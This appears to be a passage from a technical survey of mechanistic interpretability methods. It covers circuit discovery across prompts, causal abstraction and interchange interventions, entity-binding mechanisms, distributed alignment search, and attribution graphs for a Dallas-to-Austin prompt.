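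The two groups in GPT-2 Small share many components and signals. The sharpest difference is at head 9.9, one of the three Name Movers in the 2022 circuit. It receives signals at the same token in both groups, but the signals point in partly opposite directions. In the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads write a signal at "Kelly" labeled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 then attends from "to" to "Kelly". In an ABBA prompt, the indirect object is the first item of the pair, so this signal can't pick it out. The signals in the ABBA group have vaguer labels related to parallel or repeated structure.

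This comparison uses one circuit from each group, the one closest on average to the others in that group. The labels are also less certain than the signals, because a language model wrote them after reading passages on which a signal was strong, and a language model also judged how well they fitted. In a statistical test against random passages, the labels fitted 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. But the difference in direction doesn't depend on the labels. It is also consistent with the position signal that Wang and colleagues found in the S-Inhibition heads, which include 8.6, because the position to avoid changes with the order of the names.

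Whether GPT-2 Small has one mechanism for indirect objects or two depends on how detailed the description is. The circuit uses largely the same heads for both name orders, but the signals differ. The algorithm "suppress the subject, then copy the name that remains" is general enough to cover both orders, but one that specifies how head 9.9 recognises the right name needs a separate clause for each. Averaging over both orders in the 2022 dataset hid this difference.

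### Components that recur and neurons that don't

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked how much of the circuit for one prompt recurs on other prompts of the same task. They studied six tasks, from addition and indirect objects to school science questions, in five models with two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored the nodes of the network and took the top 10% as that prompt's circuit C_i. The task circuit S contains every node that appears in at least half of the prompt circuits. Reuse is then

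reuse = average over prompts of |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

which is the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. For the switching network, S would be {A}, because only A appears on more than half of the prompts, and reuse would be 0.6. For the blending network it would be 1.

They also tested whether a circuit is specific to its task. They set every node in the task's circuit to zero and measured how much accuracy the model lost on that task, then did the same with the circuits of the other five tasks. The specificity gap is the loss from the task's own circuit minus the average loss from the others. They repeated everything with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP (relevance patching), which replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total score from layer to layer.

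| Nodes | Scoring method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs recur from prompt to prompt, but removing the circuit for another task does about as much damage as removing the task's own circuit. Removing a circuit made of neurons does far more damage to its own task, but hardly any neurons recur in half of the prompts. Replacing nodes with their average activation instead of zero led to the same conclusions.

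High reuse is less impressive when the nodes are few and large. Gemma 2 2B has 234 nodes, of which 26 are MLPs, so a circuit with 10% of the nodes has about 23. In the Gemma models, more than 93% of the nodes in the EAP-IG circuits were MLPs. Any two sets of 22 MLPs drawn from 26 share at least 18, whatever the tasks or prompts, so much of the recurrence in these models follows from the small number of MLPs. A whole MLP can also appear in every prompt's circuit even if different neurons inside it are responsible each time.

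In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLPs and three attention heads appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. One of the heads gave 7.9 times as much attention to the marker that opens the text as to the body of the prompt. Such components seem to be general machinery that addition needs but that isn't specific to addition. Li and Subramani also removed only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. Except in the case of addition, removing these components hurt other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit they came from.

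Prompts that share few neurons may still share a mechanism. If one neuron responds to "Mary" and another to "Kelly", prompts with these names will use different neurons for the same step. An algorithm described in terms of names could then hold for both prompts, even though a circuit described in terms of neurons would not. Specificity also had an exception, since removing the neuron circuit for indirect objects did not change accuracy on that task.

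Li and Subramani tested in Gemma 2 2B whether features, unlike neurons, would both recur across prompts and be specific. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a small number of active features. The feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent across prompts.

### Real differences and measurement noise

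Exact patching on a fixed pair of prompts has no noise, so the noise in prompt circuits comes from approximating the effects of patches and from choosing a cutoff for which edges to include.

The approximation can account for much of the apparent variation between prompts. For example, an edge might have a mean effect of 1, with a true standard deviation across prompts of 0.5 and an estimated one of 1, in line with what Méloux and colleagues measured in GPT-2 Small. If the approximation errors are unrelated to the true effects, their variances add, so true variation would supply only 0.25 of the total variance of 1 and the errors would supply the other three quarters.

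The two scoring methods in Li and Subramani's experiments also disagreed. On the same prompt, their rankings of heads and MLPs had a correlation of 0.36, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation. For the same task, the circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an overlap of 0.23, and for neurons it was 0.16. EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so changing the method altered a circuit more than changing the task did. The contrast between components and neurons appeared with both methods, which makes it more credible than any individual circuit.

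Wu and Barez attribute the poor scores from single prompts to interactions between edges as well as noisy gradients. Each score estimates the effect of changing one edge while the others stay fixed. The effects of several edges don't simply add up, so a set of high-scoring edges may work badly together. An edge that carries irrelevant information can also have a non-zero gradient on one prompt. On single astronomy questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a quarter of the model, before its circuits beat circuits made of random edges.

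Their remedy is Best-of-N sampling:

1. Have a language model write nine paraphrases of the question.
2. Score the edges on the original and on each paraphrase, which gives ten sets of scores.
3. Build a circuit of the chosen size from each set.
4. Run all ten circuits on the original question and keep the one whose result is closest to the full model's.

To measure closeness, Wu and Barez use the bounded score mentioned earlier, normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF):

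NDF = 1 − min( |m(G) − m(C)| / |m(G) − m(∅)| , 1 )

The NDF is the circuit's error divided by the change in the metric between the counterfactual and the real question. On MMLU questions, the best of ten circuits with 5,000 edges, 1.3% of the model, had an average NDF of 0.6. Circuits chosen using scores from the original question alone needed about 200,000 edges, more than half of the model, to reach the same NDF. A single question can therefore have a compact circuit that the usual search fails to find, so the size of a discovered circuit is weak evidence of how many edges the model needs.

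Averaging the ten sets of scores did no better than using the original question alone. If gradient noise were the only problem, averaging should have helped. Wu and Barez suggest that averaging also lowers the scores of edges that matter only for the original wording. Choosing the best of ten keeps such edges, but with more attempts, some circuit is more likely to get close to the right output for the wrong reasons. The score can't be used to detect this because the same question is used to both select and evaluate the circuit.

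Wu and Barez offer some evidence that circuits from different prompts don't overlap by pure luck. For one indirect object prompt in GPT-2 Small, they compared the circuits from the prompt and its variants with the circuit from 1,000 prompts, at 500 edges each. All of them shared 66 edges, which would almost never happen if the edges were chosen at random from 32,491. Another 23 edges were missing only from the original prompt's circuit. A real difference between prompts probably doesn't explain this, since all the other circuits contained those edges. Noise in the original scores is a likelier explanation.

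A second test checked whether circuits with better scores are more useful. It used 32 prompts where GPT-2 Small strongly favoured a stereotypical pronoun. Removing gender-related features found in the best-scoring of ten circuits reduced this bias by 0.81 logits, while removing those found in the worst reduced it by 0.23. The probability gap started at 0.54 and fell only slightly, by 0.063 with the best circuit and 0.011 with the worst.

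Differences between circuits are harder to attribute to noise when they line up with a property of the prompts. Random errors would not sort GPT-2 Small's circuits by name order, which ACC++ never received as an input, but a systematic error could. For instance, the ACC++ threshold depends on the number of tokens, and templates differ in length, which might help to separate Pythia's circuits by wording. But prompt length alone is a poor explanation, because GPT-2 Small's circuits did not separate by wording with the same templates and threshold rule.

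Transfer tests are also inconclusive here. A circuit from one variant may fail on another because the search missed some edges, as the Best-of-N results suggest, and a single circuit that works on both may contain two mechanisms. Removing only the disputed components from the full model helps. In the switching network, removing A ruins performance on 60 prompts and leaves 40 unaffected, while in the blending network it does the same moderate damage on every prompt. A backup component can mask the damage, so this test needs the precautions that backup heads require.

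For a small model, researchers can also replace the estimated scores with exact ones. At two runs per edge, one prompt takes about 65,000 runs of GPT-2 Small and about 773,000 runs of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which is practical for a few disputed prompts. Exact scores remove the gradient error, but each score still describes only one edge at a time.

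## Entity binding and algorithms that hold on part of the inputs

Even exact edge scores identify only which components matter on a prompt, not what those components compute. For example, an entity-binding prompt might put a key in box D and a rose in box C, then end with "Box D contains the". At least two procedures give the right answer, "key". One finds the letter D in the list and returns the object next to it. The other determines that the question is about the first pair and returns the first object. Both are right on every prompt of this kind, so we can't determine from the answers alone which one a model uses.

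### Testing the steps of an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network's intermediate steps match those of a proposed algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) presents it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The researcher writes the algorithm as a small causal model with named variables, then proposes an alignment, which pairs each variable with part of the network's activations. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable and changing the matching activations always lead to the same output.

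The usual test is an interchange intervention:

1. Choose a base input and a source input.
2. Run the algorithm on the source input and note the value of one variable.
3. Run the algorithm on the base input with that variable set to the noted value.
4. Do the same in the network, copying the matching activations from the source run into the base run.
5. Compare the two outputs.

Step 4 is ordinary activation patching. The difference is that the algorithm gives a specific answer to compare the result with, whereas a plain patching experiment measures only how far the output moves. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs on which the two outputs match:

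IIA = (1/|X|²) · Σ 1[ A(b; Z ← Z(s)) = N(b; H ← H(s)) ], summed over all b and s in X

X is the set of inputs, b is the base input and s is the source input. A is the algorithm and Z is its variable. N is the network and H is the activations that the alignment pairs with Z. The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. When X is large, researchers sample pairs of inputs instead of trying them all.

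Suppose a network (an invented one) stores only the position of the queried pair, in one vector at the last token. A researcher believes that this vector stores the letter of the box. These are the test prompts:

| Prompt | List | Question | Position | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | key in D, rose in C | Box D | 1 | key |
| 2 | key in D, rose in C | Box C | 2 | rose |
| 3 | rose in C, key in D | Box D | 2 | key |
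| 4 | rose in C, key in D | Box C | 1 | rose |

With prompt 1 as the base and prompt 3 as the source, the researcher's algorithm replaces the letter D with the letter D, so its answer is still "key". In the network, the copied vector changes the position from 1 to 2, so the answer becomes "rose", the second object in prompt 1. This mismatch counts against the algorithm. With prompt 2 as the source, both outputs are "rose". Over all 16 pairs, the outputs match 8 times, so the IIA is 0.5.

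If the dataset had contained only prompts 1 and 2, the IIA would have been 1 for an algorithm that the network does not use, because the letter D always goes with first place in those prompts and no swap can separate the letter from the position.

### Causal scrubbing

Another way to test an explanation is to make changes that should have no effect if the explanation is right. In *Causal Scrubbing*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research treats a hypothesis as a list of activations that can be resampled without affecting the network's behaviour, then resamples them and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

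In the box example, the letter hypothesis implies that prompts asking about the same letter can exchange vectors. Prompt 1 would then receive the vector from prompt 1 or prompt 3, chosen at random. The vector from prompt 3 carries position 2, so the network would answer "rose" about half the time and the hypothesis would fail. Under the position hypothesis, prompt 1 can exchange vectors with prompt 4, and the answer stays "key".

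A common measure of the result is the share of the loss recovered, which is 1 if the scrubbed network predicts as well as the original and 0 if it does no better than a chance baseline. Like the IIA, this number depends on the dataset as well as the hypothesis, because the dataset supplies the replacement values. If the dataset contained only prompts 1 and 2, the letter hypothesis would let each prompt exchange vectors only with itself, so the hypothesis would pass without any real test.

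### Position in a list of twenty

The positional procedure used to be the standard account of binding. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) compared a language model with fine-tuned versions of it, some of them trained on mathematics. They concluded that all the models solve the binding task by tracking the position of the correct entity, mostly with the same circuit. They attributed the fine-tuned versions' higher scores mainly to better handling of the position information.

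Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this account on longer lists. The strongest earlier evidence came from lists of two or three groups. Prakash and colleagues had used seven, and there, according to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, position alone reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. The new experiments used up to 20 groups, each a pair or a triple of entities, and added two rival mechanisms:

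- The *lexical* mechanism uses the queried word to find the entity that goes with it.
- The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer that comes from the answer token and leads back to that same token.

The reflexive mechanism follows from a limit on attention in these models, where a token can receive information only from earlier tokens. In "The key is in box D", nothing about D can reach the token "key", so a later search for an object marked "D" would not find it. Instead, "key" can pass a pointer to itself forward to "D", and the question about box D picks up that pointer.

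To separate the three mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of prompts on which each one leads to a different answer. One pair looks like this:

| Place in list | Base prompt | Source prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bottle in C | bottle in Q |
| 2 | pen in A | ball in A |
| 3 | ball in Q | pen in C |
| 4 | rock in N | rock in N |
| Question | Which box is the rock in? | Which box is the pen in? |

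They copied the whole last-token vector from the source run into the base run, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. If the vector carries a position, that position is now third, and the model should answer Q. If it carries the queried word, the model should look up the pen in the base list and answer A. If it carries a pointer to the source answer, C, the model should find C in the base list and answer C. If the copy has no effect, the answer stays N.

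In Gemma 2 2B with 20 groups of three, the positional mechanism decided the answer when it indicated the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Of the other two mechanisms, the lexical one had more influence there if the answer came last in its group, the reflexive one had more if it came first, and both contributed if it came second. Many answers matched none of the three mechanisms but clustered around the position that the positional mechanism indicated, so the position signal is still present in the middle of a list but imprecise.

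The blur grew with the number of groups. Padding short lists with filler text to the length of the 20-group prompts did not change the pattern much, so the number of entities matters more than the number of tokens. The earlier evidence looked clean because it came from lists of two pairs, which have no middle. The blur may also help explain why Rai and colleagues found circuits for the first box that failed on the eighth.

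The reflexive mechanism points to an entity that is also the source prompt's own answer, so copying a vector that already contained the answer would give the same result as copying a pointer. To distinguish the two, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used source prompts whose answer did not occur in the base prompt, for example "cod" where the base list had ale, jam, pie and tea. Copying the vector did not make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did. At the earlier layer, then, the vector held a pointer that needs a matching token in the text, and by the next layer it held the answer itself.

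### One equation for three mechanisms

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms into a single causal model, which gives the entity in group i the logit

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, whose width σ varies with the place in the list. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the logit of only one group, by an amount that depends on that group's position.

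Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bell curve has a σ of 3 and adds 3.0 to the correct group's logit. It then adds 2.84 to the logit of each neighbouring group, so the correct group is only about 1.2 times as likely as either neighbour. If the lexical term adds another 3.0 to the correct group's logit, that group becomes about 24 times as likely as either neighbour.

To fit the equation, they took all 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R in a 20-group list and ran 150 interventions for each. They averaged the model's probabilities over those 150 runs, used 70% of the combinations for fitting and kept half of the rest for the final test. The score is the Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B on a task about musicians, genres and instruments:

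| Causal model | Answer first in group | Answer second | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, blurred | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues stress the contrast between the full model, which scores about 0.95, and the standard account, which scores 0.44 and does worse than equal probabilities. That version of the standard account is a weak baseline because it gives a single group all the probability. Position alone reaches 0.69 to 0.84 when the equation allows the position to be blurred. The other two mechanisms are still needed to explain the rest, and the rows that omit them show which one matters for each kind of question.

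The 0.95 score measures how well the equation matches averages over 150 runs, so it doesn't show how well the equation predicts the model's response to one particular prompt. The score also covers only the 20 candidate answers and ignores every other word the model might produce. The equation has separate lexical and reflexive weights for each of 20 places, so it has none for a twenty-first.

Within those limits, the pattern appeared on two tasks in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In two of those models, it appeared on all ten tasks. It also persisted under random changes to the wording of each group. However, filler sentences between the groups changed the balance of the mechanisms. With 10,000 tokens of filler, Gemma's position signal almost vanished in the first half of the list, except in the first group, and the lexical mechanism weakened. The same three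 mechanisms seem to operate on short and long prompts, but weights fitted to one length may not suit the other.

On an ordinary prompt, all three signals indicate the same group. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the position signal agree with one of the other two, the model consistently gave the answer that both indicated. The share of answers attributed to each mechanism therefore comes from runs in which the experimenters made the signals conflict. These shares are a good guide to the signals' relative strength, but removing one signal on an ordinary prompt might leave the answer unchanged, as with backup heads.

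### Comparing prices in Alpaca

These binding experiments copied the whole last-token vector, but a variable often takes up only part of a vector and is spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to learn a rotation of the vector such that swapping some of the rotated coordinates has the same effect as swapping the variable in the algorithm. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to also learn how many coordinates each variable needs.

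They applied it to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model that follows instructions. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes if an amount of money lay between two given prices and no otherwise, and it got 85% of the answers right. They tested four algorithms, all of which would solve the task perfectly:

| Algorithm | Variable to swap | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 |
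| Left and right boundary | the same, plus whether it is below the upper price | 0.86 |
| Midpoint distance | the midpoint between the two prices | 0.70 |
| Bracket identity | the pair of prices | 0.72 |

With a random rotation, the IIA was about 0.50 for the boundary algorithms and 0.60 for the other two. As an example of a swap, suppose the base prompt asks whether $4 is between $2 and $6, and the source prompt asks whether $1 is between $3 and $7. The source amount is below the lower price, so copying the result of that comparison into the base run should change the base answer from yes to no.

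The top two algorithms are compatible because they describe the same procedure at two levels of detail. The first includes the check against the upper price in its final step, while the second represents it as a separate variable.

The rotation contains 16.8 million fitted numbers, so it could have learned to force the right answers on the training prompts without finding anything that Alpaca uses. Wu and colleagues therefore tested whether alignments that they had already learned still worked after changes to the prompt:

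- An alignment they had trained with the bracket $5.49 to $8.49 had an IIA of 0.94 there and 0.95 with the bracket $2.51 to $5.51.
- Adding irrelevant text before the instruction left the IIA at 0.83, where Alpaca's own accuracy was 0.84.
- Asking for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no" also gave 0.83. The alignment fitted less well only near the output, where the model has to choose the actual word.

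They repeated the search on a network of the same design with random, untrained weights, which could not do the task. The best alignment DAS found in its first layer had an IIA of 0.69, only slightly above the 0.66 obtained by always predicting the most common answer. The IIA of that alignment fell to zero on all the changed prompts and was also zero on another untrained network.

These tests are good evidence that the boundary checks are part of how Alpaca does the task, and that the alignment doesn't depend on one wording. But in every test, the task is to decide whether a number lies between two others. On the prompts that Alpaca got wrong, the IIA was 0.71, so the algorithm describes those runs less completely.

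### Many algorithms for one network

More than one explanation can pass the same intervention test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for every explanation that met the usual standards and found 85 sub-networks that gave the right answer on their own, with an average of about 536 ways to read the neurons of each one as logic gates. They also started with two candidate algorithms and found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm.

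The task has only four combinations of inputs, so more data of the same kind could not show which explanation is correct. The median number of gate readings rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

The counts probably overstate the disagreement. In another of their exclusive-or networks, four formulas had perfect alignments. Two of these, "not both inputs, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", are the same computation, and their alignments use the same neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 reversed. Other alignments differ only in which of two neurons stands for "at least one input is 1", which may reflect redundancy in the network rather than competing explanations of it. But the objection doesn't depend on the exact number, and the Clock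 and Pizza algorithms are competing explanations that differ in substance.

Méloux and colleagues suggest either accepting several explanations, as long as each helps to predict or control the network, or tightening the standards, for instance by requiring researchers to justify everything an explanation leaves out. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. They concede that language models may behave differently from toy networks, but argue that anyone who thinks so should show why.

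Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, push the objection further. DAS uses a rotation, which is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map between activations and variables. They prove that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, under a few conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
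- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations exist that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Roughly, if every input produces a different vector, then the vector identifies the whole input. A sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm's answer from that vector and pick a vector that makes the network produce the answer. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performed.

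Spurious alignments also occur in practice. Sutter and colleagues tried to align Pythia models of several sizes with an indirect object identification algorithm whose single variable records the order of the names. With a complicated non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) reached 100% even for models with random weights. The prompts were held out, so testing on new prompts of the same kind does not rule out a spurious alignment.

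One reply is to test on prompts that differ in kind, as in the Alpaca experiment, where the alignment with random weights collapsed on the first new bracket. This is probably the best available check, and Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. Passing the test is still not conclusive, because a complex map trained on many kinds of prompts could pass on many kinds of prompts.

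Restricting the map also helps. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect alignment only after full training, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy on the task. Non-linear maps also needed fewer layers as training went on. How simple a map can be is therefore some evidence of what the model has learned. But the restriction assumes that the model stores the variable linearly. If it doesn't, a linear search will miss a real mechanism, and there is no agreed rule for how much complexity to allow instead.

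The binding experiments avoid this problem because copying a whole vector involves no learned map. But copying the whole vector gives little information about which part of it carries which signal. The experiments also don't rule out a fourth mechanism that leads to the same answers as the first three on every pair of prompts in the test. To distinguish it, someone would have to think of it first and then write prompts on which its answers differ from theirs.

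## An attribution graph for one prompt about Dallas

An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt contributed to each other and to the output. Researchers can draw one without a candidate algorithm in mind, then read the steps off the graph. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents such graphs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of the prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

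A person would probably go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The model could output "Austin" by taking the same two steps inside one forward pass, or by having memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

### Replacing the MLPs

Individual neurons make poor units for such a graph because most respond to several unrelated things. How strongly one feature affects another through an MLP also depends on which neurons are active, so it changes from prompt to prompt. A transcoder, a separate network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, avoids both problems. It uses a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and each feature reads along one fixed direction and writes along another. The main motivation for transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) was to analyse circuits through MLPs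 in a way that doesn't depend on the input.

The Dallas graph uses a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a_1 + D_{2→ℓ} a_2 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual vector at layer ℓ, a_ℓ contains the feature activations there, and ŷ_ℓ is the CLT's reconstruction of the MLP's output. E and D are the reading and writing weights. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise returns zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises feature activity, so that few features are active at once. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token, and its normalised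 reconstruction error is 21.7%.

The replacement model uses the CLT's reconstructions in place of the real MLP outputs. Ameisen and colleagues tested one built from an 18-layer research model, using prompts that the original model got right without being very confident. The two models agreed on the most likely next token in 50% of cases. Errors build up because each layer's errors alter the input to the next, and a replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time can't explain a particular answer.

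### The local replacement model

To explain one answer, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for that prompt only:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its activations.
2. Compute which CLT features are active.
3. At every layer and token, add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction.
4. Hold the attention patterns and the LayerNorm denominators at their values from the original run.

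The only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold, so the input to a feature is a plain sum over earlier features, token vectors and error terms. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is the weight of the edge between them:

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

The first factor is the activation of s on this prompt. The second, w, is the strength of the connection along every route that doesn't pass through another feature. If the only route is the residual stream, w is a virtual weight, which is the same for every input and measures how closely the directions s writes align with the direction t reads. Other routes run through attention heads and depend on the attention weights, which vary with the prompt, so the virtual weight alone can't determine an edge from a feature at "Dallas" to one at the final token.

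Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a threshold of 3.0 and receives these inputs (the numbers are invented):

| Source | Activation | Connection strength | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| "say a capital" feature | 3.0 | 0.60 | 1.8 |
| "Dallas" feature | 2.0 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Feature for other Texan cities | 1.0 | −0.40 | −0.4 |
| Error term | – | – | 0.5 |
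| Total input | | | 4.2 |

The total is above the threshold, so the feature's activation is 4.2. Without the "Texas" feature the total would be 2.2, and without "say a capital" it would be 2.4. Both are below the threshold, so the feature behaves roughly like an AND of the two. The edge from "Texas" has a weight of 2.0, but removing "Texas" lowers the activation by the full 4.2. An edge weight measures how much a source contributed to the feature's input, which can differ from the effect of removing that source.

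Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. In the example the absolute values add up to 5.0, so "Texas" supplies 40% of the input. If the "Austin" feature in turn supplies half of the input to the "Austin" logit, the influence of "Texas" on the answer by this route is 0.2. With N as the table of scaled edges, the influence along routes of every length is

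N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and all but one edge in 500. The cutoffs are arbitrary, as they acknowledge, and a pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes. The last step is therefore manual, and researchers gather features with similar roles into groups called supernodes.

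### Exact at one point

On the prompt studied, every activation and logit in the local replacement model equals the original's, because the error terms make up any difference. A transcoder with no features would also match exactly, since the error terms would carry the whole output of every MLP. A better measure of the features' contribution is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes through features instead of error terms. In one example graph Ameisen and colleagues made with the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, this share was 0.61 after pruning.

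Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. For instance, 9 + 6(x − 3) approximates x² near x = 3. Both equal 9 at x = 3, and they are 9.60 and 9.61 at 3.1, but 27 and 36 at 6. The prompt corresponds to the point where the approximation matches the function. A different prompt has different error terms and attention patterns, so it needs a new graph.

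Intervening on the same prompt also moves the activations away from the point where the local replacement model matches the original. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but they differed considerably more in later layers. The graph is therefore a hypothesis about how the original model would respond, and testing it requires intervening on the original model.

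### From Texas to California

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features feed "Texas" features. Features for the word "capital" feed a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. Both "Texas" and "say a capital" feed "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin". The graph also has direct positive edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning and a shortcut operate side by side. One late feature lowers the logit of "Austin" where "Austin" is likely to come next, much as the Negative Name Movers do in GPT-2 Small.

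They then tested the groups by setting their features to negative multiples of their original activations. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with words that aren't capitals.

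For the strongest test, the researchers needed features for another state, so they drew a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". This graph had the same shape, with California and Sacramento in place of Texas and Austin. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features, the model's answer became "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, although some needed larger activations.

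The swap is essentially an interchange intervention for a two-step algorithm in which the state is the middle variable. It is better evidence than the inhibition results, because many kinds of damage could make "Austin" less likely, but few would produce the capital of the state whose features the researchers had activated. It still has limits as a test of the graph. The patching method fixes the attention patterns and the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, so some of the graph's direct edges will necessarily appear in the results. The informative outcomes are the indirect effects and the final answer. The researchers also typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect.

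The sizes of the interventions matter too. A JumpReLU feature never has a negative activation, and Ameisen and colleagues often activated new features well beyond their usual range because smaller changes tended not to alter the output. The result shows that the model's later layers can read a state from these features and output its capital. It doesn't show how much of the original "Austin" came through "Texas" and how much through the shortcut, because a strong enough "California" signal could overpower both.

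### What one graph supports

Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. The Dallas graph and its interventions support the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a two-step mechanism for finding a state capital and used it on this prompt. They don't show how often the model uses that mechanism, even for questions about capitals. If the prompt had been drawn at random from some task distribution, a single success would justify 95% confidence only that the mechanism operates on more than 5% of that distribution. But the prompt wasn't drawn at random, because the published examples are ones where the method worked.

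Attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, by their own rough estimate. This measures how often the method succeeds, not how often the model uses a simple mechanism, since the model may have used equally simple steps on the other prompts that the CLT failed to capture. Their work on rhyming poems has the same ambiguity. In about half of the poems they examined, they found features for a planned rhyme word that were active before the line began. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the CLT has no features for some of the planned words. They also expect their selection of examples to be biased by what the tools can detect.

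Comparing graphs can underestimate how general a mechanism is, because a CLT often splits one concept into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Two graphs can therefore share a step without sharing any features, and Lindsey and colleagues treat the generality they detect this way as a lower bound.

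### Combining many graphs

One way to generalise is to compare the shapes of graphs instead of their features. Lindsey and colleagues repeatedly saw a source reach its target both directly and through an intermediate feature, as "Dallas" reaches "Austin". Biologists call this motif a coherent feedforward loop. Almost every prompt had several routes in parallel. These are informal observations about the successful cases, without counts, and a recurring shape is little evidence of what any feature in it represents.

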